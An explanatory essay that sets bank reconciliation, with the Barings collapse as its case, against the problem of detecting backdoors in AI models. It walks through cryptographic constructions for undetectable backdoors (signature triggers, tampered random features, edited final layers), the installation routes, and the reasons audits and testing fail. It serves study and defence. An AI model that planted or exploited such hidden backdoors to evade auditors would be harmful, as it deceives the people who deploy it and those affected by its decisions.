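# Undetectable backdoors in AI models and the limits of bank-style reconciliation

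## What a bank reconciliation checks and what it presupposes

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and investigating every difference. Banks reconcile their own books against the records of exchanges, trading partners and custodians, which are firms that hold securities for others. They do this because clerks make mistakes and traders occasionally take unauthorised positions and hide them. A company that develops AI models faces a related danger, since an employee may plant a backdoor, a mechanism that makes a model behave as the planter chooses on certain inputs and normally on all others. Whether reconciliation would also work for AI models depends on the conditions it requires. These conditions usually hold in banking, so bankers seldom have to consider them.

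### One break, from statement to explanation

Suppose a bank trades stock-index futures. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a fixed price on a later date. The exchange's clearing house stands between them and collects a required deposit from each, called the margin, which here is $10,000 per contract. The bank records each trade from the trader's ticket, and the clearing house records it in its own books. At the close on Tuesday, a clerk compares the two records.

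| | Bank's books | Clearing house's statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts held | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Margin due | $4.0m | $4.5m | $0.5m |

A difference that a reconciliation finds is called a break. The clerk who investigates this one works in settlement, the "back office", and does not trade. Half a million dollars divided by $10,000 is 50, so a single missing trade of 50 contracts would explain both lines, and the clerk does not need to look for a separate error in the cash.

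Timing is the most common innocent reason for the bank's records to differ from the clearing house's. If the bank closes its books at four o'clock and the exchange at five, trades in the hour between produce a difference that disappears the next day. But suppose the clearing house's list for Tuesday contains a purchase of 50 contracts at 11.42 in the morning, well before either close, and the bank has no ticket for it. The entry carries a trader's number, so the clerk rings the desk and spends the morning finding out what happened. If the trader forgot to write up a client's order, the client confirms it, someone enters the trade and the records match. If no client confirms it, the 50 contracts are the bank's own, and it has a position that nobody approved.

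The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, sets rules for money that firms hold for their clients. Its *CASS 7.15 Records, accounts and reconciliations* requires a firm to compare its balances, currency by currency, with the latest statement from the bank that holds the money, and to investigate any difference that timing alone does not explain. Firms that deal daily should in most circumstances make this comparison every business day. Until a difference is resolved, the firm must assume that the record showing the greater need for money is right and cover any shortfall with its own money. These rules protect clients and do not govern a bank's own trading, but by the same logic our bank would post the extra $500,000 first and dispute it afterwards.

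The companion rules on securities, in the FCA's *CASS 6.6 Records, accounts and reconciliations*, also bar a firm from reconciling transactions in place of holdings. This month's purchases and sales can agree line for line even if the total still contains an error from last year.

### What made the clerk's job easy

People in finance disagree about what assets are worth, but the number of contracts the bank holds is not a matter of judgement. At Tuesday's close it held either 400 or 450, and both parties counted in the same unit, so one of the two figures was wrong.

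The clearing house also had no interest in agreeing with the bank. If anything, it had reason to dispute a wrong figure, since it carries the risk if it collects margin on 400 contracts when there are 450. This is why the client-money rules distinguish internal from external reconciliations. In an internal reconciliation, a firm compares its own ledgers with one another, and the FCA forbids it to use outside figures. In an external one, it compares its ledgers with a third party's records. An internal reconciliation will find an arithmetic error, but it is much weaker against a clerk who has falsified all the ledgers consistently. To detect that, the firm needs records kept by someone else.

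Finally, the clerk could find the mismatch by simple subtraction and trace it to one of a few possible causes (timing, a missing ticket, a wrong account, or a trade nobody authorised). The clerk could confirm or rule out each cause by making a phone call or checking a document.

A bank reconciliation presupposes a definite quantity, a second record kept by someone with no stake in the result, and differences that are easy to find and possible to interpret. The most famous failure of this control happened even though all three conditions were met.

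### Barings and account 88888

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of trades made by one employee in Singapore. Nick Leeson had arrived there in 1992 and became general manager and head trader of a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. He was betting on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains. Managers in London believed that he was exploiting small price differences between the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, and the one in Osaka, which is low-risk because a trader who buys on one exchange and sells on the other is little affected by whether prices rise or fall.

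The losing bets went into an account numbered 88888. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003) summarises a later High Court judgment that described how the account was used. Leeson booked unauthorised trades there and moved in positions he had failed to match by the end of the day. He also altered the prices of legitimate trades to make them look more profitable, at the account's expense, and kept the account out of the reports that went to London.

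He could do this because he ran settlement as well as trading, so the clerks who should have checked his tickets took orders from him. Drawing on a confidential report for the failed bank's administrators, Gleeson (1995) wrote in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* that Leeson ordered staff to shred the office copy of the account's statement and give him the other copy.

According to Kuprianov's *Derivatives Debacles* (1995), the hidden losses had reached £208 million by the end of 1994. After the collapse eight weeks later, they stood at £827 million, and closing out the positions brought the total to £927 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia compared these sums with the group's recorded capital of roughly £350 million and observed that the bank might have survived if the loss had been discovered at the end of 1994.

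Leeson's case met all three conditions. At each day's close, account 88888 held a whole number of Nikkei futures. SIMEX cleared those contracts and demanded margin on them, so Leeson could hide the trades from London but not from the exchange. The bets also needed cash, and from early 1994 much of it came from the London office, in dollars, on requests that named no individual customer. Staff there only had to ask which positions the money was for to find the break.

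Barings paid without getting an answer. Gleeson reports that the requests arrived at the end of each trading day, in round amounts. The London office worked out how much clients' positions required and seems to have assumed that the rest was for another Barings company, Baring Securities Japan, which in fact had its own funding. Nobody did a complete reconciliation. The sum that London could not match to anything grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

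### Would the check have worked?

The Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) on 18 July 1995, and Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented the findings to the House of Commons that afternoon. Clarke said that Barings' London office had advanced the money without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position (Hansard, 1995). If managers had examined the information that came with the requests, they should have discovered that it was "meaningless". Barings was apparently lending its clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and no one asked why. Some information on the secret account was also available in London, but nobody there analysed it.

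*Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* relates that two Singapore inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that details of the margin calls on all of Barings's Singapore trades went to Baring Securities every day. So the second record existed, and Baring Securities already had a copy of much of it.

Whether the check would have worked depends on which check was used. Comparing balances would have failed, because Leeson made sure that account 88888 stood at or near zero whenever anyone was likely to look. In 1992, a payment from London reached the bank on 1 October, but the Singapore books showed it arriving on 30 September, the last day of the month. From February 1993, there were false entries at most month ends, reversed the following day.

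The subsidiary's auditors for those years, Deloitte & Touche in Singapore, verified what customers and SIMEX owed and were owed, and found nothing wrong. Maitland Chambers notes that the court did not blame them for omitting a test for open positions, since an auditor may assume that an account with a zero balance has no open positions. Their procedure would have caught any unauthorised trading unless someone had fraudulently brought the balance to zero, as had happened here.

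A different comparison did expose Leeson, and the auditors had the figures for it. SIMEX's rules obliged the Singapore company to collect considerably more margin from its customers than it had to deposit with the exchange. In the 1993 accounts, however, the deposit at SIMEX exceeded the margin held for customers. Some of the positions at SIMEX therefore belonged to no customer, which meant that the company was trading for itself. *Court rules Deloitte was negligent in Barings collapse* (Mesure, 2003) quotes the judge, who called the imbalance "an indication of unauthorised trading". The judge held that the auditors should have pursued it and revealed what Leeson was doing. The hidden loss at the date of those accounts was a little over £20 million. This finding is the best evidence for the claim, because a court reached it after hearing both sides and it concerns a particular break with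 a specific meaning.

The outside record was not entirely reliable either. SIMEX calculated the margin on clients' positions from data that the Singapore office supplied, and Leeson arranged for one client's holdings to cancel against another's, mainly those of Baring Securities Japan against account 88888, so that the calculated margin came out too low. London's own figures on clients also came from Singapore, through a data feed, so a clerk in London who compared the funding requests with that feed would have been comparing two sets of figures that both came from Leeson. He could not alter the total contracts that the exchange had cleared or the cash that had moved, but he was partly responsible for how those totals were divided among clients.

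A reconciliation also achieves nothing unless someone follows up the breaks it finds. On 5 January 1995 SIMEX asked Barings's Singapore office about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin on account 88888, which it identified by number. Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Barings was warned twice about disaster two warnings of disaster* that six days later a senior exchange official wrote to Simon Jones, Barings's chief operating officer for securities in Asia, to complain that Barings had not adequately explained the discrepancy. Around the same time, Barings in London decided that the client loan accounts needed a proper reconciliation after all, and gave the job to Jones and Leeson.

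In February Tony Railton, a settlement clerk from London, finally went through the Singapore accounts and could not make them balance. Kuprianov writes that Railton pursued Leeson for over a week and got a meeting on 23 February, but Leeson excused himself and never came back. Colleagues then went through the papers in Leeson's office and traced the gap to account 88888 in about ninety minutes. Critics of Barings have wondered whether some of them already knew where to look, but even allowing for that, the search took little effort.

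Legal obstacles kept some Singapore documents from the inquiry board, Leeson declined to co-operate, and the board could not establish whether he had acted alone. These gaps do not affect the central point, because the evidence of London's payments and the exchange's demands did not depend on his testimony. A more serious doubt is that managers who ignored a letter from the exchange might have ignored a reconciliation too. So the claim holds only in a narrower form, that comparing positions and margin with the exchange's own totals would have exposed the trading at least a year before it destroyed the bank, if the comparison had been made by someone who did not answer to Leeson and had the authority to stop the payments.

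Opinions differ on Leeson's double role. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up control of the back office, and the official inquiry treated the failure to act on this as a serious lapse. The High Court, however, considered it usual among small brokers in Singapore for one person to run both sides, and thought the arrangement added only minimally to the risk. Separating duties is a control in its own right, but it also matters for reconciliation because a second record is of little use if the same person can write in both.

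### Models, weights and backdoors

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with its weights through many successive layers, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The code for this arithmetic is short enough for an engineer to read, but the weights number in the billions or more, and no engineer wrote any of them.

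A model's weights come from training. Software starts from random values, runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the one the developer wants, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then does the same with the next example, and continues for a very long time. Developers usually follow the main run with shorter ones on selected data, for example to teach the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The result is a file of numbers with which the model does what the developer wants on the inputs the developer has tried.

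A backdoor is stored in that file. Imagine a model that reviews changes to a bank's payment software and flags security flaws. It does this well, except that it approves any change containing a certain odd phrase in a comment, even if the change has flaws. The phrase is the trigger, an input or a feature of an input that activates the backdoor. Ordinary models have blind spots too, so a reviewer that misses a flaw has not necessarily been tampered with. A backdoor differs from an ordinary blind spot in that somebody put it there, knows the trigger and can use it whenever they choose.

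Quite a few people at a developer could plant a backdoor. Those who collect, filter or label the training data can slip in examples that teach the unwanted behaviour, which researchers call poisoning. Some of them may be contractors who never see the model. The engineers who write and run the training code control more, including the random numbers from which training starts. Anyone with permission to overwrite the stored weights can edit or replace the file after training. Each of these routes is an installation channel, and they leave different traces. Editing a finished file makes it differ from any record somebody made of it earlier. A few bad examples among billions create no such mismatch, because they act before there are finished weights to record. The closest equivalent to Leeson would be an engineer who trains a model and also runs the tests that decide whether it is fit for release.

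### The same file, or the same behaviour?

One part of the bank's control, comparing your own record with one held by an outside party, carries over almost unchanged. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Under the common standard SHA-256, it is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly produce two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore compute the hash of the weights on the day it approves a model, leave a copy of the hash with an outside party, and compare it every morning with the hash of the file running on its servers.

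Comparing a model file's hash with the one recorded at approval is a proper reconciliation. The hash is a definite value, and an outsider with no incentive to report a false match can hold the second copy. A mismatch takes minutes to find and means that the file is not the approved one. The check would detect an employee's changes to the weights after approval or an intruder's replacement of the file.

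Comparing the hashes would not catch anyone who tampered with the model before the file was approved. If the backdoor went in through the training data, the approved file already contains it, and the two hashes will match for as long as the model is in use. In Barings's terms, the developer has confirmed that the ledger is the one the auditors signed, but not that its entries correspond to anything on the exchange.

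All three conditions are hard to meet for a model's behaviour, which is a response to every possible input rather than a single quantity. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts just 100 items long, and testing covers a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a trigger turns up once in a trillion random inputs. A developer who runs a billion random tests will miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10⁹), which is about 99.9%. Real testers do not pick inputs at random, and they can beat these odds with a clever guess about what a planter might want. But the planter chooses the trigger and can make it as rare as they like.

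There is also no second record to check a model against. SIMEX had a record of Leeson's contracts because it was the other party to them. No institution is in that position with a model, holding a list of the right output for each input. A developer who had such a list would hardly need the model. Developers instead work from written descriptions of how the model should behave and collections of test questions with approved answers, which are useful but far from complete.

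When a strange output does appear, it is also much harder to interpret than 50 missing contracts. Models make mistakes for many reasons, most of them innocent, and there is no ticket or client to check the output against.

The remaining option is for an inspector inside the company to read the weights themselves. The inspector can see every weight, which is more access than Barings' London office had to its Singapore records. But a single weight, unlike a ledger entry, means almost nothing on its own, and cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some backdoors escape every test that runs in a feasible time. A file hash can show that the weights are the approved ones, but it is unclear what record could show what they will do.

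## The first proofs that a backdoor can be hidden

A bank that wants a model to decide on loan applications may lack the computers or expertise to train one, and may pay another company to do it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts from this case and calls the outside company Snoogle. Snoogle supplies a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests it on applications it has withheld from Snoogle. If the decisions are mostly right, the bank can expect about the same accuracy on similar applications in future.

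This test reveals almost nothing about inputs that rarely occur. Snoogle could plant a backdoor and then sell what the paper calls a "profile-cleaning" service. A customer whom the bank would refuse sends Snoogle the application. Snoogle changes a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount, and the classifier approves it. An employee who trains models for their own company has the same opportunity as an outside supplier like Snoogle.

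For years before this paper, some researchers published ways to hide backdoors and others published tools that found them. "Undetectable" meant only that the existing tools had failed. Goldwasser and colleagues defined the term and proved that, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem, some backdoors meet the definition and no existing or future tool can detect them.

### What "undetectable" means

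The definition involves three procedures. Train is the honest one. It takes the data and returns a classifier h, which labels every input +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier ĥ together with a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder turn an ordinary input into a trigger. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that gets the opposite decision:

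ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x)

The altered input must also stay within a fixed distance of the original, for example by differing in only a few entries.

Now suppose that someone tosses a coin to choose between Train and Backdoor, runs the chosen procedure, and hands the resulting model to an auditor, who has to say which it was. Any method the auditor might use is a distinguisher. Its distinguishing advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

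| Pr(auditor answers "backdoored" when given ĥ) − Pr(auditor answers "backdoored" when given h) |

An auditor who guesses has an advantage of 0, one who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every distinguisher that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined relative to a number n that the planter chooses, such as the length of a secret. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. The planter can therefore make detection infeasible by increasing n, which takes only modest extra computation.

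Under the definition, the backdoored classifier must be as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise the auditor could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. So the bank's check on held-back applications cannot detect any backdoor that meets the definition.

The definition is harder to meet when the auditor can see more of the model. An auditor with black-box access can run the model on chosen inputs and see the outputs, while one with white-box access can read the whole model, including every weight. A backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor with white-box access is much harder to build, and Goldwasser and colleagues needed a different construction for it.

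### A signature in the small change

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It adds a trigger rule inside the model to test whether an input is a trigger, and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged.

A simple version of the rule treats the application as a string of ones and zeros, divided into 128 groups. A secret list specifies whether the number of ones in each group must be odd or even, and the rule fires only if every group matches. A given input matches each entry with probability one half, so it passes the whole rule with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Anyone who knows the list, however, can make any input pass by changing at most one bit per group. The weakness is that the model must contain the list, so an auditor who reads the model finds the list and can then make triggers too. An outsider who collects enough triggers can also make new ones.

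Digital signatures remove this weakness. A signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the private signing key can compute a string called a signature for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check that the signature fits the message, but that key doesn't help them produce a signature. Snoogle puts the verification key in the model and keeps the signing key, which is the backdoor key.

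Each input then has three parts: the body of the application, one bit for the decision that Snoogle wants, and a space for the signature. The backdoored classifier checks whether the third part is a valid signature on the other two. If it is, the classifier outputs the requested decision. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's decision.

A 128-bit signature takes up 39 decimal digits, so the five-field form in the example has hardly any room for one. A fuller application that lists twenty sums of money to the cent has forty digits in the cents alone. Snoogle could store a signature in the cents without changing anything a loan officer reads.

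Black-box access provably cannot reveal the backdoor, because the original and backdoored classifiers give the same output on every input that lacks a valid signature. To see a difference, an auditor would have to submit an input that contains one, and the signature scheme makes it infeasible to produce a valid signature without the signing key. An auditor who has read the model and knows the verification key may realise that there is a backdoor, but still cannot activate it.

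The construction needs only one assumption, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To see how they lead to signatures, suppose Snoogle only needs to sign a single "yes" or "no". It picks two long random numbers, one for each answer, applies the one-way function to both and publishes the results. To sign "yes", it reveals the first number. Anyone can apply the function to that number and compare the result with the published one, but nobody else can produce the number for "no" without reversing the function. Signing long messages many times takes more machinery, but cryptographers had shown by 1990 that any one-way function is enough for that too. Practically all cryptography depends on one-way functions, so these backdoors are possible if any kind of cryptography is, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible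 Doors* notes. A bank that lets customers log in over the internet already relies on the same assumption.

### Why customers cannot go into business for themselves

Signatures also give the backdoor a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Someone who has seen many triggers, even for inputs they chose, is no better able to make a new one.

Suppose a customer buys a cleaned application and passes it to a neighbour. The neighbour copies the cents into their own form, but the signature is valid only for the first customer's name, income and address, so the check fails and the bank refuses the loan. A thousand cleaned applications would not help either, because the neighbour would still have to forge a signature for the new application, and standard schemes are designed to resist forgers who have seen signatures on any messages they choose.

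Most classifiers make some mistakes that nobody planted, and an outsider can often cause one by slightly changing an input. The changed input is called an adversarial example. No backdoor can prevent outsiders from finding these, so the formal definition requires only that seeing triggers does not make an outsider better at finding adversarial examples.

Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business and also hampers an investigation, because the bank cannot reconstruct the signing key from the applications it has received. But if the bank can open the model and find the verification key, it can run the backdoor's signature check on its archived applications and identify every one that Snoogle altered, and so everyone who has used the backdoor.

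### How many tests would it take?

Without access to the weights, the bank can only test. By the same arithmetic as for the one-in-a-trillion trigger earlier, N random tests all miss a trigger of frequency p with probability (1 − p)^N. For a trigger that turns up once in 10,000 inputs, this falls to 5% when

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 tests have a 95% chance of hitting such a trigger at least once. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes 3/p tests, where p is the chance that a single test hits the trigger.

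| Share of inputs that are triggers | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.00003 seconds |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1,750 years |
| 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1.0 × 10³⁹ | 2 trillion times the age of the universe |

The last row is for a 128-bit signature with only one valid string per message. If a bank had run a billion tests every second since the universe began about 13.8 billion years (4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) ago, it would have run 4.4 × 10²⁶ tests, with about a one in 800 billion chance of finding even one trigger. Signatures in use are usually longer than 128 bits because their designers also have to defend against forgery methods that are more efficient than guessing.

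Even these figures slightly overstate the tester's chances of detecting the backdoor, because a hit is useful only if someone notices it. If the backdoor always produces an approval and half the test applications deserve one, half the hits will look like correct decisions.

A tester who guesses what the planter wants can beat these odds when the trigger is an unusual phrase, but not when it is a signature. The proof covers every feasible strategy, including one that chooses each test based on earlier results, because any strategy that worked could be used to forge signatures.

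### Opening the model

A bank that reads the model will probably find the signature check. Michael Kim, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine that the check might just be a separate piece of code attached to the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also wrote the check as a small four-layer network, which would look more natural inside a larger one, but they could not prove that an auditor would overlook it.

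For their white-box result they assumed a much more demanding client. The bank now specifies the architecture, the training data and the training algorithm, and reads every weight of the finished model. The algorithm is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces classifiers of this form:

h(x) = sign[ w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) ]

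The input x is a list of d numbers. Each g is also a list of d numbers, which the algorithm draws at random from the normal distribution (the bell curve). It computes g·x by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w and leaves every g and b as drawn.

The quantity g·x + b is the phase of a cosine, measured in full turns. Adding a whole turn to the phase changes nothing, whereas adding half a turn reverses the sign of the cosine:

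cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Snoogle picks a secret list k, the backdoor key, and draws each g so that g·k lies very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5, −0.5 or 7.5. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds k to the input. This shifts every phase by a whole number of turns, which has no effect, plus half a turn, which flips the cosine's sign. Suppose three features have cosines of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, with weights 2, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, so the classifier approves. Adding the key changes the cosines to −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5 and the sum to −1.8, so the classifier refuses. Adding the key can also turn a refusal into an approval.

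This works for any weights w, so it doesn't matter how the client trains them. The only condition is that the sum must not be too close to zero, because the products g·k are only approximately half-integers and the small errors add up.

### Why the auditor cannot see the pattern

An auditor with white-box access can see every g. What has to stay hidden is that their products with one particular list cluster around half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues relied here on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had studied in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d numbers from the normal distribution. In one version of the problem, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other,

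z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√d, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which version the pairs come from.

Among pairs of the second kind, those with z close to one half have γ(y·s) close to a half-integer, so their y's have the property that Snoogle needs, with γs as the key. Cryptographers call the distribution of these y's "Gaussian pancakes". The points look like a cloud of ordinary normal points from every direction except along the key, where they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. In 100 dimensions, with γ at its minimum of 20, the layers are 0.05 apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1. A slightly wrong direction blurs the layers together, and there are far too many directions to try them all.

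The proof, which does not depend on this picture, shows that any feasible test for the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Anyone with such a test could take a batch of lists of unknown origin, use them as the g's, train a classifier on top in the normal way and apply the test. The result would show whether the batch came from the ordinary cloud or the layered one. Bruna and colleagues had shown that telling the two clouds apart is at least as hard, for a quantum computer, as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

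Snoogle has run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, and only the random numbers are wrong. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) therefore treats training randomness as a way to install a backdoor, separate from the data labels that poisoning uses. If the bank demanded a mathematical proof that Snoogle had followed the algorithm exactly, Snoogle could supply one unless the bank could also certify the random numbers. Snoogle could even hand over the random numbers afterwards without exposing the backdoor, because no feasible test distinguishes them from properly generated ones.

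Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second white-box construction to show that the result does not depend on cosines. It uses ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The classifier averages many random ReLU features and approves if the average exceeds a threshold. Snoogle draws the random lists with slightly more spread in one secret direction, which involves only a few entries of the input. Moving the input in that direction makes the values entering the ReLUs more variable. Since a ReLU cuts off the negative half, more variation raises the average, and the input crosses the threshold. This backdoor can only turn a refusal into an approval. Finding the secret direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis. The hardness of that problem is based on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a small group of points, all connected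 to one another, hidden in a random network. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a clique much smaller than the square root of the network's size.

### The random-feature backdoor in ordinary code

The 2022 paper contained proofs but no program. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built the cosine version with two standard Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main model had 64 input entries and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 of those entries.

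The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its decisions. In theory the figure should be close to 100%. It fell short because the tolerance let the products g·k differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1, and across 1,200 features these errors were large enough to overwhelm some of the sums. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 raised the figure to 99.8% or 99.9%, depending on how the program generated the lists.

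Collins and colleagues then used six statistical tests, three on the random lists and three on the model's outputs, to try to tell the backdoored model from a clean one. None showed a significant difference. They repeated the main comparisons in ten configurations, with keys that changed between 8% and 50% of the input entries, and again found no significant difference.

This is weaker evidence of undetectability than it may seem. To check that their tests were not too weak, Collins and colleagues also ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests seldom raise false alarms, but to show that they can catch a backdoor, one would need a cruder backdoor that they do catch. The tests were also general-purpose, and no auditor adapted them to this construction or chose inputs in response to earlier outputs. The models were also tiny. Hardness proofs of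 this kind concern what happens as the dimension grows, and Collins and colleagues say they do not know whether their sizes are secure. An ordinary computer can easily solve lattice problems in a few dozen dimensions, so an auditor who attacked the underlying problem directly might well find the key.

The experiment is much better evidence about how hard the attack is to carry out. Anyone who can write scientific software could do it, including most of the technical staff at an AI developer.

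### What the key is worth

The white-box backdoor is harder to detect than the one based on signatures, but its key is much easier to steal. Activating it means adding the same list k to every input. A customer who buys one cleaned application can subtract the original from it to get k, then use k to clean other people's applications.

They can also take the key to the bank, which can then check in seconds whether the fractional parts of the products g·k are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be in an honest model, or bunch around one half, as they do in Snoogle's. Bunching is close to proof of tampering. Collins and colleagues point out that the planter also runs a risk if the bank keeps its incoming applications, because the log could show the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated ones, even if inspecting the model reveals nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether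 any backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and undetectable to an auditor who reads the weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the 2022 paper does not address what an outsider could achieve without the key. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the best adversarial examples that the key holder can produce with the best that anyone else can feasibly find. A strength above one means the key gives its holder an advantage. For the cosine construction, the strength is below one. An outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as the key holder's, a point that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

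In the 2026 implementation, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key to the inputs as a control, and it reversed 48.9% of the decisions. They read this as chance level, which shows that the real key is special, but it also means that a random change reverses a decision about half the time. The key in their main model is about 6.3 units long. A shift of that length in an ordinary direction typically moves each phase by several turns, by a different amount for each feature, so the new sum is almost unrelated to the old one. If attempts on the same input are roughly independent, five random shifts have about a 97% chance of reversing its decision at least once.

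So a patient outsider with a copy of the model could do anything the key lets Snoogle's customers do. With the key, customers need neither the copy nor the time to experiment with it. A loan applicant usually gets one attempt and cannot run the bank's classifier at home, so a change that works the first time is still worth paying for.

The key would matter more in a classifier that had no adversarial examples of its own, which many researchers are trying to build. Suppose that someone invents a training algorithm that guarantees a robust classifier, and that an undetectable backdoor exists for this algorithm. The backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example next to every input, yet no feasible test could tell it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, in that case, no feasible test of the finished model could certify robustness. Their paper therefore also considers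 defences that do not depend on detection, such as adding random noise to each input before classifying it.

### One hidden layer

Goldwasser and colleagues say their findings show that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is fair for a client who can only run the model, because the signature construction applies to every classifier and, as they also proved, can be made to survive further training. But the claim is too broad for a client who can read the weights, because both white-box constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of features between input and output, and that layer must keep the random numbers it started with.

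Training a modern network normally adjusts every layer, so it may erase a pattern hidden in the random starting values. Proving anything about a network with many layers is also much harder, because each layer transforms the output of the one before. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that it becomes "way, way, way more annoying to actually prove stuff". Or Zamir, another of the four authors, suggested starting with the first layer of a deep network, where the random numbers act directly on the input, and combining proofs with experiments for the rest.

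## Hidden backdoors in deep networks and language models

For deep networks, Zamir suggested starting with the first layer. In 2026 one group did so, while another hid a backdoor in the last layers of finished image classifiers. Both proved limits on what an auditor with white-box access can learn from the weights. Each proof requires a definition of an honest model, and its value depends heavily on that definition.

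### Editing a finished classifier

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with an honestly trained classifier. Its early layers, the encoder, turn an image into a list of d numbers, where d is between 384 and 4,096 in their models. One or two final layers, the only ones the planter edits, turn that list into a score for each category, and the model picks the category with the highest score.

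With a single final layer, each category has its own list of d weights. To get a category's score, the model multiplies this list by the image's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The planter picks a secret direction s, a list of d numbers of which only about √d are nonzero, and adds a random multiple of s to each category's weights. The largest multiple goes to the category that the planter wants triggered images to receive. The planter then computes the trigger, a faint pattern that pushes the encoder's output along s when added to almost any image. The trigger changes no pixel by more than 24 steps on a scale of 255.

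Suppose the push has size 5, and the multiples are 2.0 for the wanted category and 0.3 and −1.1 for two others. The trigger then raises the first score by 10 and the second by 1.5, and lowers the third by 5.5. An ordinary image has only a small component along the secret direction s, so its scores should hardly change. If there are two final layers, the first passes the push on to a second secret direction.

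To hide s, the planter also adds independent random noise to all the weights in the edited lists. Choudhary and colleagues define the honest model as the original classifier with this noise but without the multiples of s:

honest reference = original weights + noise

backdoored model = original weights + noise + multiples of s

Finding s in the noise is a case of sparse principal component analysis, the problem behind the ReLU backdoor of 2022. The proof is similar to the one for the cosine backdoor. Adding pure noise to a clean classifier's weights gives exactly the honest reference, and adding noise with extra spread along a hidden direction gives exactly the backdoored model. Any test that separated the two models would therefore also solve the sparse problem. If that problem is infeasible, the advantage of every feasible test tends to zero as d grows. The proof gives no rate for this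 decrease, so the guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures.

### What the experiments measured

Choudhary and colleagues built backdoors into three types of classifier, each trained on three image collections, with ten runs of each combination. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photographs, the trigger made the classifiers put between 93.5% and 99.6% of images in the chosen category. On traffic signs, which have 43 categories, the averages were between 61% and 75% and varied widely from run to run. Across three published detectors, the mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12 (0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN).

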